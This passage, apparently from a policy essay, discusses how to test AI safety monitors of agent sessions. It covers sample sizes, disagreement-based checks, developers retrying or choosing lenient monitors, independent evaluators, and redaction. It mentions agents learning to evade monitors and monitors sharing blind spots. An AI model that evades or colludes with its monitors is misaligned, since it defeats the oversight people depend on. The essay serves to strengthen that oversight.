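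This test needs many more violations than the simple one because random error in all four miss rates adds up. Detecting the 8-point difference in the table with 80% probability takes about 600 violations by each agent, or somewhat fewer if the monitors tend to miss the same ones. The violations should also be the agents' own, since a monitor may treat its own family's real mistakes differently from examples that other models wrote.

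### Checks that need no answer key

Testers know the correct answers for planted violations but not for most real sessions. They can still prove that some monitors are inaccurate by measuring how often the monitors disagree.

Suppose a rule requires each monitor to judge at least 90% of cases correctly. Two monitors judge the same 100 sessions and disagree about 30. In each disagreement, one of them must be wrong, so they made at least 30 errors between them. If both met the standard, they could have made at most 20. The tester can therefore conclude, without reading any sessions, that at least one monitor has broken the rule.

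Accuracy is a poor standard when violations are rare, because a monitor that never flags anything classifies nearly every session correctly. The same reasoning works with separate limits on misses and false alarms. Suppose each monitor is allowed to miss at most 10% of violations and wrongly flag at most 2% of harmless sessions. Out of 1,000 sessions, monitor A flags 20 and monitor B flags 120.

If monitor A meets the limits, its 20 flags include at least 90% of the violations, so there are at most 22 violations. If monitor B meets the limits, its 120 flags include at most 2% of the harmless sessions, so there are at least 103. These cannot both be true, so at least one monitor breaks the rule, whatever the real number of violations is.

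Logic alone can't identify which monitor is at fault, and adding a third monitor may not settle the question. Suppose monitor C disagrees with monitors A and B in 25 of 100 sessions, while A and B agree with each other. Under the 90% accuracy rule, either C made more than 10 errors or A and B both did. A majority vote would go against C, but A and B might be copies of one model. A person should read some of the disputed sessions before deciding which monitor is at fault.

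These checks detect only disagreement, which is their main weakness. Two copies that approve everything will never trigger an alert, and neither will two different monitors with the same blind spot. The checks therefore work worst for the monitors that are least independent. The checks also assume that every case has one correct answer, but a vague request may allow two reasonable verdicts.

A rule that punishes disagreement would make the problem worse. A developer could avoid alarms by replacing the dissenting monitor with a copy of another one, or by training the monitors to agree. A safer rule would require a person to review disagreements and impose no penalty for them.

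### Who chooses, pays for and replaces the monitor

Even a good test can let through a poor monitor if the developer is allowed repeated attempts. A monitor with a true miss rate of 20% has an 8% chance of passing the test with 100 planted violations. If a developer tries ten such monitors, each on a new set of violations, the chance that at least one passes is about 57%. The developer can then use that monitor and report a genuine test result.

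To prevent this, the developer could name its monitor before the test and publish the results for every monitor it has tried. The tester should also fix the passing score in advance. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards*, which sets terms for assessing clinical AI products, similarly requires assessors to lock the test scenarios and scoring criteria before they see any output. The applicant can correct factual errors but cannot control the ratings.

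The developer could still choose the most lenient of several monitors that pass. To prevent this, an outside evaluator could draw the monitor at random from those that pass, as was done with auditors in the Gujarat experiment. The developer would need a right to object, for example if a monitor is too expensive or raises so many false alarms that the agent becomes useless. It should have to show the measurements behind the objection, because a developer might also complain of false alarms when a monitor catches more real problems than the developer would like.

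The same outsider could set the maximum miss rate and leave other settings to the developer. The developer could then make the monitor stricter without asking for approval.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund.

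A common fund is better suited to paying the people who test monitors than to paying for the monitors, because a monitor has to run wherever the confidential logs are, usually on the developer's computers and at the developer's expense. A rule can protect the monitor's budget by requiring the developer to repeat the test after any change to the monitor's instructions, reasoning time or threshold. Giving testers a fixed term that the company cannot end early would partly address Bak-Coleman's concern about future access, though they might still hope for another term.

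Developers also need to be able to replace a monitor quickly, for example when an agent has learned to evade it. A waiting period would leave the agent poorly monitored, so the rule could allow immediate replacement and require a full test within a few weeks. The developer should keep a working copy of the old monitor so that an outsider can compare the two on the same sessions. If the monitor belongs to another company, the developer may be unable to keep a working copy once that company withdraws the model.

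Finally, someone outside the company has to see the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and say that there were redactions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. A monitor's miss rate would help competitors very little, so a rule could forbid redacting it while keeping the test cases secret. The test cases have to stay secret anyway, even from the developer, which could otherwise train its monitor to recognise them.
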